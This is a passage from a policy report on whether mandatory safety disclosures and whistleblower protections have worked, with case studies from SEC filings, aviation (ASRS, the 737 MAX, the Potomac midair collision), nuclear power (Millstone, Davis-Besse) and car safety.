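Financial regulators have long relied on companies to describe their own risks. Since 2005 the SEC has required most public companies to include in their annual reports a section on risk factors, which is the closest thing in finance to a safety plan.

The accounting researcher John Campbell and four co-authors examined the new risk sections in 2014 and found that companies facing greater risk wrote more about it, and that companies exposed mainly to one type of risk gave that type more space. Investors also appeared to use the information, since it was reflected in share prices and in measures of how risky the market thought a company was. Critics had expected the sections to be useless because a company's lawyers want to list every conceivable danger, so that no investor can sue over an omission, and such a list tells a reader very little.

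Evidence from a longer period is less encouraging. In a 2017 paper, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence studied annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports grew longer, more repetitive and harder to read, and contained more boilerplate (standard wording that could appear in almost any company's report). The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of the extra length. New legal requirements explained most of the growth.

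These findings are more consistent than they seem, because a company can write mostly boilerplate and still reveal something by what it chooses to emphasize, and professional investors are paid to notice this. An investor needs to know only that a company is risky, and can respond by paying less for its shares, but someone trying to prevent an accident needs details such as which valve sticks and how often. Research showing that investors respond to risk warnings therefore provides little evidence about whether the warnings reduce the risk, and a lower share price may not lead managers to make any particular repair.

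### The SEC's four-day rule on cyber incidents

Since December 2023, public companies have also had to report serious cyberattacks. Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K gives them four business days, but the clock starts when the company decides that the incident is material, which means important to a reasonable investor. Suppose intruders enter a network on the first day of a month and the company's staff find them three weeks later. If lawyers then need ten days to decide that the attack is material, investors may learn of it about five weeks after it began, and the company will have met its deadline. (It must make the decision without unreasonable delay.)

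Materiality also makes the rule a poor way to protect anyone other than investors. A theft of 20,000 patients' records could be catastrophic for some of the patients but immaterial to a company worth $200 billion. The mine-safety rule avoids this problem because it covers every severe violation, regardless of its effect on the share price.

There is little evidence that the SEC's rule has made companies more secure, and researchers will find it hard to produce more. Researchers studying mines could compare two groups that the same inspectors visited, but no inspector counts successful intrusions at companies exempt from the SEC's rule. If the companies it covers report more intrusions, they could be suffering more attacks or just reporting them more honestly.

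The rule's future is uncertain. Banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the incident requirement in May 2025, according to the unsigned web page *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*. That November the agency dropped its lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds and its security chief over earlier cybersecurity disclosures. In January 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on changing the cyber rules, and in April the American Bankers Association and four other groups again called for repeal, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports. The requirement was therefore still in force that spring. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a late-November review by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes what looks like a line-by-line revision of the SEC's non-financial disclosure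 rules but does not mention repealing this one.

The associations argue that investors would still be protected after repeal, because companies would still disclose material incidents under older, more general rules. If the SEC keeps the requirement, they want it to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption, according to the legal blog Free Writings. That threshold may be reasonable for investors, who mostly care about losses, but it would be a bad one for a safety system. If an intruder reached the controls of a chemical plant and left without touching them, he would have caused no harm, but engineers at other plants would still want to know how he got in.

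### Are most disclosures a waste of paper?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should largely give it up. Their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argues that people do not read most of what companies must give them, do not understand much of what they read, and rarely make better decisions as a result. Typical examples are mortgage papers, medical consent forms and the terms of online services. In their view, simplifying the forms does not solve the problem, because the underlying decisions are complicated and each new disclosure competes for attention with hundreds of others. Lawmakers keep adding more because these laws cost the government little and offend few people.

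Defenders of disclosure in dangerous industries can reply that these examples mostly concern consumers and patients. A borrower may sign one mortgage in ten years, but a regulator's engineer reads safety reports every week, can ask the company for missing information, and may have the power to shut the plant. The mine-safety rule could rely on fund managers, who already read financial filings, rather than on miners' families.

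That is a good reply to the claim that nobody reads disclosures, but it doesn't justify every mandate, because expert readers run out of time too. The officials who approved the Challenger launch had several inches of review papers and did not learn about the waived constraint on the seals. The false figures in the Toxics Release Inventory stayed on the website of an agency full of specialists. Regulators have limited attention, just as ordinary readers do, and a longer report uses up more of it.

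Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about lawmakers also applies beyond consumer forms. After the deaths at Upper Big Branch, Congress chose a reporting rule, though it could have paid for more inspections or raised the fines, as it had after other disasters. The rule seems to have helped, but nobody has shown that it helped more than the alternatives would have.

### What separates the mandates that worked

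| Requirement | Who establishes the facts | Who can react | Evidence of safer behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records in financial reports | Government inspectors, for violations | Investors and the executives who sign | Violations down 11 percent, injuries down 13 percent |
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Workers, where unions are strong | Violations down 73 percent at similar workplaces within 5 km |
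| Toxics Release Inventory | The plant, often by estimate | Neighbours, journalists, the EPA | Large reported falls that monitors only partly confirm |
| Risk factors in annual reports | The company | Investors | Informs share prices; effect on the hazards unclear |
| Four-day cyber rule | The company | Investors | Little so far |

The two clearest successes relied on facts that government inspectors had established, so companies could not choose a more favourable estimate or avoid a bad result by declining to test, which is tempting when they do the testing themselves. Both policies also publicised specific violations at a named company, which an executive can fix, whereas a general warning that accidents may happen does not identify anything to fix.

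People who read the disclosures could also hurt the company, investors by selling their shares and workers by making demands. Neighbours of a polluting plant have a stronger interest in its emissions than any fund manager does, but they usually have less influence over the plant's managers. Johnson's results for areas with weak unions suggest that people with an interest but no influence achieve very little.

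Conclusions about inspectors need some caution, because researchers can judge a mandate only if someone independent records what happens afterwards. Inspectors recorded the violations that mines and factories had to worry about, as well as the data that showed improvement. A rule that relied entirely on self-reports might work just as well but leave no proof. The difference between the top and bottom of the table therefore partly reflects what can be measured.

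A harder limit is that a company can reduce violations and injuries, which are common enough to count, without addressing the rare failure that kills 29 people at once. For example, the solvent plant's reported chemical releases could fall every year while the springs in its valves kept corroding.

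## How have reporting systems and whistleblowers worked in aviation?

In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 percent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). With so few crashes to learn from, airlines and regulators rely heavily on reports of smaller failures and accidents that nearly happened. The law requires some of these reports and protects employees who report their own companies. Airlines and regulators collect other reports in confidence.

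### Compulsory reports and protected ones

In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Separately, manufacturers must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, about defects that have caused, or could cause, a listed hazard. They have 24 hours to report but, as with the SEC's cyber rule, that period starts only when the manufacturer determines that it has a reportable defect.

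EU Regulation 376/2014 also requires individuals, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, to report listed safety events within 72 hours of learning of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the event points to a safety risk, the employer must also send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally send the final results within three months.

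In return, the regulation protects people who report. If an authority learns of an unintentional breach only because someone reported it, the authority and the employer generally may not take action against that person. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

In 2000, the US Congress passed a law known as AIR21, which bans airlines from retaliating against employees who report suspected violations of FAA rules or other federal laws on airline safety. An employee who is punished for reporting has 90 days to complain to OSHA. For its first twenty years, the law generally didn't cover employees of aircraft manufacturers, who know the most about how a design can fail.

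### Why pilots send their reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

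The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", in the agency's words, quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976.

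A report passes through the system in these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing an incident or hazard. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it, with the name, to the Justice Department or the NTSB, and to the FAA.
3. Two analysts read every other report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.
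4. The analysts combine reports about the same event and may telephone a reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes everything that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original.
6. Reports that the analysts have selected for detailed study go into a public database.

The returned strip is useful to a pilot who has broken a rule by mistake. Suppose a captain descends 300 feet below her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA. The FAA may not use her report against her, but it could still learn of the mistake from radar. In that case it may record a violation, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

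- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

These limits keep the programme from protecting reckless pilots. The waiver applies only to the FAA's penalties, so an airline could still discipline a pilot who files a report. Confidentiality is her main protection against that, and the FAA states that nobody has breached it under NASA's management.

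NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first. By 2023 the monthly average was 8,841, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and the monthly total now usually exceeds 10,000. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent slightly more than half of the 8,846 reports from February 2026. Since 1976, NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

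### Why the number of reports does not measure danger

Some alerts lead directly to corrections. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative said the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, an FAA office found that two charts had conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged to fix them. NASA cannot order such changes, so it depends on the cooperation of whoever receives the alert.

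NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger reforms, including modern training in how crews work together and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA is assessing its own programme here, but the claim seems plausible, since pilots are well placed to notice when conversation distracts them.

Nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented, as NASA acknowledges. Unlike the mine-safety rule, ASRS has no comparison group, because it has accepted reports from the whole country since it began. Over the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, better warning systems and better training. The long fall in deaths is therefore consistent with either a large or a small effect from confidential reporting.

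The number of reports cannot settle the question either, because it depends on both how many incidents occur and how many people choose to report them. Monthly reports have increased more than twentyfold since 1976, while flying has become much safer. Annual reports fell 39 percent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

The FAA notes that some people may also file reports to reduce their own culpability, though it thinks this has become less common. Others never report because they haven't heard of the system or think the incident was too minor. NASA does not investigate most reports, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. A single report can reveal a hazard, but even thousands may not show how common it is, so SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistic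 based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, contained flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots who did not know about the software could not report hazards in it. The aircraft's larger engines could push its nose up in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

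That sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The following sequence comes from records of that investigation and of a Justice Department case.

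| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judges the result catastrophic |
| 2013 | Boeing staff discuss describing MCAS as part of an older system, since a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training |
| December 2015 | An engineer asks whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS |
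| March 2016 | Boeing extends MCAS to low speeds and lets it move the tail about four times as far |
| November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot sees the low-speed behaviour in a simulator and tells a colleague that he has unknowingly misled regulators |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers that an alert for disagreement between sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft, but does not tell the FAA until after the first crash |
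| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urges his superiors to stop production because exhausted staff are making mistakes |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
| December 2018 to February 2019 | Pierson, now retired, writes to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash |

Boeing had to show the FAA that its design met safety standards and give an accurate account of MCAS to the FAA group that decided how much extra training pilots needed. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud that group. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the change that let MCAS operate at low speeds. Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the change, but the group did not have that information.

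The deception may have been more complicated than the settlement suggests. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had failed to tell him about the change. If they were right, the information failed to reach the right people inside Boeing before any similar failure inside the regulator.

The FAA also relied on Boeing's own staff to do much of its checking. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, about 1,500 Boeing engineers acted on the agency's behalf, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 25 engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60 Boeing engineers. Some of these Boeing employees knew about the 2012 simulator test and did not pass the result to the FAA.

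### Warnings before and between the crashes

An incomplete near-miss report contributed to the first crash. The day before, MCAS had forced down the nose of the same Lion Air aircraft on another flight. That crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written account left out the strongest warning and how they had regained control. As with TWA 514, the next crew did not learn how an earlier crew had survived the same hazard.

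The accident investigation identified the danger fairly quickly, and within weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the problem and reminded pilots how to respond. In November 2018, a MAX captain complained through ASRS that the flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The following month, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, apparently trusting the reminder to protect passengers until then, but another MAX crashed before the fix was ready.

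Insiders gave warnings over a longer period. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the House committee's findings, engineers raised concerns about MCAS during its design, years before either crash, and Boeing dismissed them or dealt with them inadequately. Pierson warned about conditions in the factory, not MCAS, before the first crash and again before the second. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal complaint after the second crash. He later told Senate staff that flaws in the aircraft's old crew-alerting system had been "creatively hidden or outright withheld" from the FAA.

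Ewbank and Pierson were among seven insiders who let the Senate committee name them. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, described an earlier case in which an FAA engineer told managers that the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure. Boeing's design did not have one, and the FAA grounded the 787 after battery fires. Collins says the changes that allowed it to fly again included a steel box like the one the engineer had proposed.

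Stronger legal protection might not have revealed the truth about MCAS in time. As far as the public record shows, the engineers who questioned it during its design did not take their doubts outside Boeing. The one who asked about the sensor may have accepted his colleagues' answer that pilots would react quickly. Even an engineer convinced of the danger might have struggled to qualify for protection, because AIR21 covers reports of violations, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House Transportation Committee considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

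Democratic staff wrote both congressional reports, and the people who helped them had grievances against Boeing or the FAA, so their accounts of motive deserve some caution. Still, the House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records, and Boeing's admissions in the criminal case support the central claim that it misled a part of the FAA.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress strengthened both tools in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A manufacturer seeking approval for a large airliner must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, and explain how that system could fail. The manufacturer must also update the FAA as it learns more.

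Other provisions address how well the FAA can use the information it receives. The agency must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating work on critical safety features. Manufacturers must also run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, tracing their causes and correcting them.

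The act extended AIR21-style whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. Whistleblowers still have to connect a report to a violation, but the new disclosure duties indirectly make this easier. An engineer who knows that her company has hidden a dangerous system from the FAA can now point to a specific rule it has broken.

The agency was slow to implement the act. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, and a year after the act passed it had not proposed the rule on safety management systems, which it finalized in 2024.

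In January of that year, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. A disclosure rule could not have revealed the removal through records, since there were none, but a worker who noticed that the bolts were missing could have reported it.

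The FAA then received more than a hundred reports from Boeing employees in the first months of 2024, compared with about a dozen in all of 2023. The increase was probably due to publicity, which prompted people to speak and gave them reason to think that the FAA would listen. Conditions in the factory probably had not worsened enough in a few weeks to explain it, and the legal protection for manufacturers' staff was already three years old. Doubt that anyone would act was also common among the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied.

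### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was following an approved route that passed beneath the landing path to one of the runways. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see airliners and avoid them. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the airliner in sight, but investigators concluded that the crew did not know a collision was coming.

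The hazard was already in the FAA's records. The figures below come from the NTSB's analysis, which its chairwoman presented in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

| Source | Period | Events near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tracking of aircraft positions | October 2021 to December 2024 | An airplane and a helicopter within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height, about 390 times a month |
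| Cockpit systems that order pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 orders a month |
| Radar data on two helicopter routes | 2018 to 2025 | A helicopter within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane, 5.6 times a month |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, about 18 a year |

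These figures show how much voluntary reports can miss. The automatic system recorded about 4,700 close passes a year, or roughly 260 for each pilot's report. Most were probably not near-collisions, because two pilots who can see each other may legitimately fly that close. But the much stricter 500-foot measure still gives about 67 events a year, nearly four times the number of pilots' reports. Pilots may not report an aircraft they never noticed, or a close pass that has become routine. (Pilots and controllers also reported close calls through other systems, so 18 a year is a minimum.)

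The FAA also had the automatic data, but this better measurement did not solve the problem. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 as possible safety risks. FAA reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. They also did not normally check the voluntary reports.

Besides reporting individual incidents, controllers at the airport formed a working group after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013. The group proposed moving or closing the route. Members told investigators that higher management never explained why it rejected the idea. The group later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The agency refused, partly because it used that word for hazards on the ground.

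Controllers had already sorted through the evidence, identified the route and suggested a remedy. The NTSB included the failure to act on such recommendations in its finding of probable cause, along with the placement of the route and overreliance on pilots seeing each other. If the FAA had only had raw data, it would have had a fairly good excuse, because the danger was harder to recognise among thousands of reports than it is now, and thousands of close passes had ended safely. Controllers also get many false alarms, and one study estimated that between 81 and 87 percent of their automatic conflict alerts are a nuisance.

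The FAA was also judging its own work, because it had designed the helicopter routes and employed the controllers. Accepting the working group's proposal meant admitting that its route was unsafe and perhaps slowing traffic at a crowded airport. NASA's independence protects people who report hazards to ASRS, but an alert still goes to the organisation that has to make the change.

Fear of retaliation explains only part of what went wrong. Controllers at the airport said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and they filed 520 reports between 2011 and August 2023. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation, some employees spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One safety specialist waited until her retirement was final, then said that she had been harassed for resisting unsafe practices and that colleagues had several times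 not filed compulsory reports.

Army pilots felt free to raise concerns but hardly used the formal reporting systems. The brigade's safety manager said its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The Army also did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew above the route's height limit.

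The people best placed to prevent a repeat of a near miss often never heard about it. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system reacted to a helicopter without such a system, the helicopter's pilot might not notice anything unusual, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator changed its procedures once it learned that its helicopters had triggered these warnings, which suggests that notifying operators earlier might have achieved as much as a new regulation.

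In January 2026, the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on the midair collision over the Potomac River (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). It asked the FAA to define objectively when two aircraft are too close, publish a database of such encounters, and notify everyone involved while the data are still available. It also asked for an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation. Since the collision, the FAA has used its position data to search the rest of the country for places where helicopters and airplanes come too close.

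## What happened in nuclear power and car making, which use both tools?

American nuclear operators and car makers both have long lists of things they must report, and the law protects employees in both industries who speak up. The main difference is when they must report. A nuclear operator must report a weakened safeguard even if nothing has gone wrong, while a car maker's regular reports mostly count complaints, claims and deaths.

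### What a nuclear operator must report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US nuclear reactors. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a rule in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires operators to notify the NRC's operations centre within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. *Licensee event report system*, also in the eCFR, requires a written report as well.

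| Deadline | Events that trigger a report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency; a deliberate departure from the plant's operating limits to deal with an emergency |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned triggering of the system that stops the reactor; an event for which the company plans a news release |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to a main safety barrier; a fault that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
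| 60 days, in writing | Most of the technical events above, and others, such as a single cause that disables two independent parts of a safety system |

Several of these triggers cover faults that could have disabled a safeguard, even if they did not, so a plant may have to file a report when nobody has come close to injury. During an event, the operator must also report any plant behaviour it does not understand, so it cannot wait for an explanation. A single failed component is often exempt if a backup was working. This reduces trivial reports, but a fault common to many components may first appear as one such failure.

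These rules would have made it harder for the invented solvent company to keep quiet. Two of its six valves stuck for the same reason, and if they counted as independent parts of a safety system, the company would have had to report the failures within 60 days. The regulator would then have learned of them about eight months before the fatal burst.

The written report must make sense to someone who knows reactors but not that particular plant. It gives the cause of each failure (if known), the maker and model of each failed part, and any similar events at the plant. Operators of other plants can use those details to check their own equipment.

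Part 21 of the same regulations covers companies that build plants or supply safety parts. According to eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), individual directors and senior officers have a duty to report dangerous defects. eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect and its evaluation* gives a company 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect, five working days to inform a responsible officer, and two more days to notify the NRC. Notification can therefore take almost ten weeks. As with the SEC's cyber rule, the clock starts late, in this case when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem.

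### Protection for nuclear workers

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects an employee who tells her employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refuses to take part in one, or testifies about nuclear law before Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Until 1992, she had 30 days. The burdens of proof are the same ones disputed in *Murray v. UBS*.

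The nuclear rules go further than Sarbanes-Oxley by giving the safety regulator, the NRC, a role in enforcement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) allows the NRC to fine an employer that retaliates, or to suspend or revoke its licence. The NRC maintains that it can act without waiting for a Labor Department finding, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. Beri and Baker recommend this kind of proactive enforcement for AI. The nuclear rules also forbid any employment or settlement agreement that would discourage an employee from taking information to the NRC.

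Companies must also ensure that the information they give the NRC is complete and accurate in all material respects, and they have two working days to report anything they have identified as having a significant implication for public safety. The two-day duty applies only if the company has identified the information as significant, so it doesn't arise if an engineer sees a danger but nobody with authority agrees with her.

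### Millstone

George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, exposed a practice at the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut that the NRC had tolerated for years. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, but less as time passes. During refuelling, workers move fuel from the reactor into a pool of cooled water. If they move too much too soon, the pool's cooling system may not keep up.

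Millstone's safety analysis covered two cases. In the normal case, workers would move about a third of the fuel 150 hours after shutdown. In the abnormal case, they would move all of it, but only after 250 hours. The company actually moved all the fuel at almost every refuelling. According to the NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), the company started moving fuel too early in ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991, and in seven of those it started before 150 hours had passed.

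The company filed an incident report in October 1993, more than a year after the issue had come up internally. The report described a hypothetical early start and left out the dates of at least seven real ones. The NRC noted a violation in 1994 but did not formally cite the company for it. Five years later, it concluded that it would have taken stronger action if it had known all the facts.

In August 1995, Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC directly. They alleged that Northeast Utilities had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained changes to it with false statements (NRC staff paper, 1996). The agency's Inspector General investigated and in December published *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate* (listed by the NRC Office of the Inspector General).

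The regulator had known more than the incident report contained. The NRC's chairman wrote in a letter to a senator that the agency's regional staff were aware that Millstone moved its whole core (NRC (1995)). Time's *Nuclear Warriors* reports that the NRC's project manager for the reactor had known about the practice all along, but did not realise until June 1993 that it was a problem. Galatis contributed by comparing this familiar practice with the document that was supposed to govern it.

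The NRC accepted only part of the petition. The violations concerned the early starts, the missing safety evaluations and procedures, and the incomplete information. The NRC decided that routinely moving the whole core was not a violation, and it still encourages the practice to reduce risk during shutdowns. The company had described the practice to NRC staff at a meeting in 1988. The pool never exceeded its temperature limit.

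The investigations also found wider problems. All three Millstone reactors stayed shut for about two years, and in 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million for long-standing failures in engineering and in correcting known problems. In its letter to the company, *EA-96-034* (1997), the NRC blamed managers for neither encouraging workers to report safety issues nor acting on their reports. It had already fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised concerns.

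Those fines had not solved the problem. Workers at Millstone had made many complaints about safety and harassment since the late 1980s, and an NRC review group found that the company still handled them badly after repeated citations. In October 1996 the agency ordered the company to hire independent overseers of how it handled employees' concerns before restarting any reactor. Two contract workers still lost their jobs in 1997 after criticising a manual for the plant's motor-operated valves. The NRC proposed an $88,000 fine for that (NRC (1999)), a small sum for a company with three idle reactors, so the restart condition probably gave managers a much stronger reason to change.

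Complaints by workers and consumer groups also led to a federal criminal investigation, according to Grist. In 1999 Northeast Utilities pleaded guilty to 23 felonies (25 according to Nuclear Engineering International) and agreed to pay $10 million. It admitted faking the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operators' licences in papers filed with the NRC, according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

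### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio came closer to a serious accident. In early 2001, inspections at another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC required operators of similar reactors to explain how they had inspected their nozzles, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency and the company compromised on a 16 February shutdown.

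About three weeks after the shutdown, workers repairing a nozzle found a football-sized hole next to it. Boric acid from the leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the pressurised water. NRC analysts later estimated that the lining might have burst after another 2 to 13 months of operation.

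FirstEnergy's answers to the NRC had helped keep the reactor running. The company gave the agency the impression that it had inspected the vessel head thoroughly in earlier years, although hardened acid deposits had hidden part of it. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it paid $28 million. The NRC had already fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then.

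The eight-hour rule did not help before March 2002 because it applies only to damage that somebody has found. The NRC's demand for an inspection led to the discovery of the hole before anyone was hurt, but the agency could have insisted on an earlier date. Its Inspector General concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay, which the NRC's chairman disputed. The NRC and FirstEnergy had also failed to interpret signs of the damage, such as rust particles that kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors.

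Juries convicted two former Davis-Besse employees of deceiving the NRC. One of them, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, said that he had pressed for a proper cleaning of the vessel head and that FirstEnergy had fired him for raising safety concerns. His case shows how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from a participant in the deception. Section 211 does not protect an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer, so someone who has signed a misleading document takes a risk by coming forward later.

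### Early warnings about cars

A car maker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The company can delay the notice by taking a long time to decide whether a defect exists. After the Firestone deaths, Congress passed the TREAD Act of 2000 to get information to NHTSA sooner.

Under the act's early-warning rules, larger manufacturers report to NHTSA every quarter. They list each claim or notice they have received that attributes a death or injury to a possible defect. They also give total numbers of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property-damage claims and field reports (accounts of problems from dealers, fleets or the company's own staff), sorted by the part of the car involved. A company must send these figures whether or not it thinks there is a defect, so NHTSA can in principle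 see a pattern that the company has missed or does not want to disclose.

Much of this warning arrives after a crash, and all of it depends on the company's record-keeping. In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million for reporting failures, including its failure to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over eleven years. Honda attributed the omissions to computer coding and data entry errors and to an overly narrow reading of the rules.

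### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the power steering failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

The engineer responsible for the switch approved it in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification for resistance to turning. Drivers and GM's test staff soon reported stalls. The company treated the stalls as an inconvenience because a driver could still steer and brake, and for years the people handling the complaints did not connect the stalls with the airbags. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators who later compared older and newer cars could not tell from the records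 that the switch had changed.

A Wisconsin state trooper linked the ignition switch to the airbag failure in his report on a fatal crash in 2006. He noted that the key had been out of position and that the airbags had not inflated, and he cited a GM bulletin to dealers about the switch. Both GM and NHTSA had his report by 2007. That year, NHTSA staff considered a formal investigation of airbag failures in these cars but decided against it.

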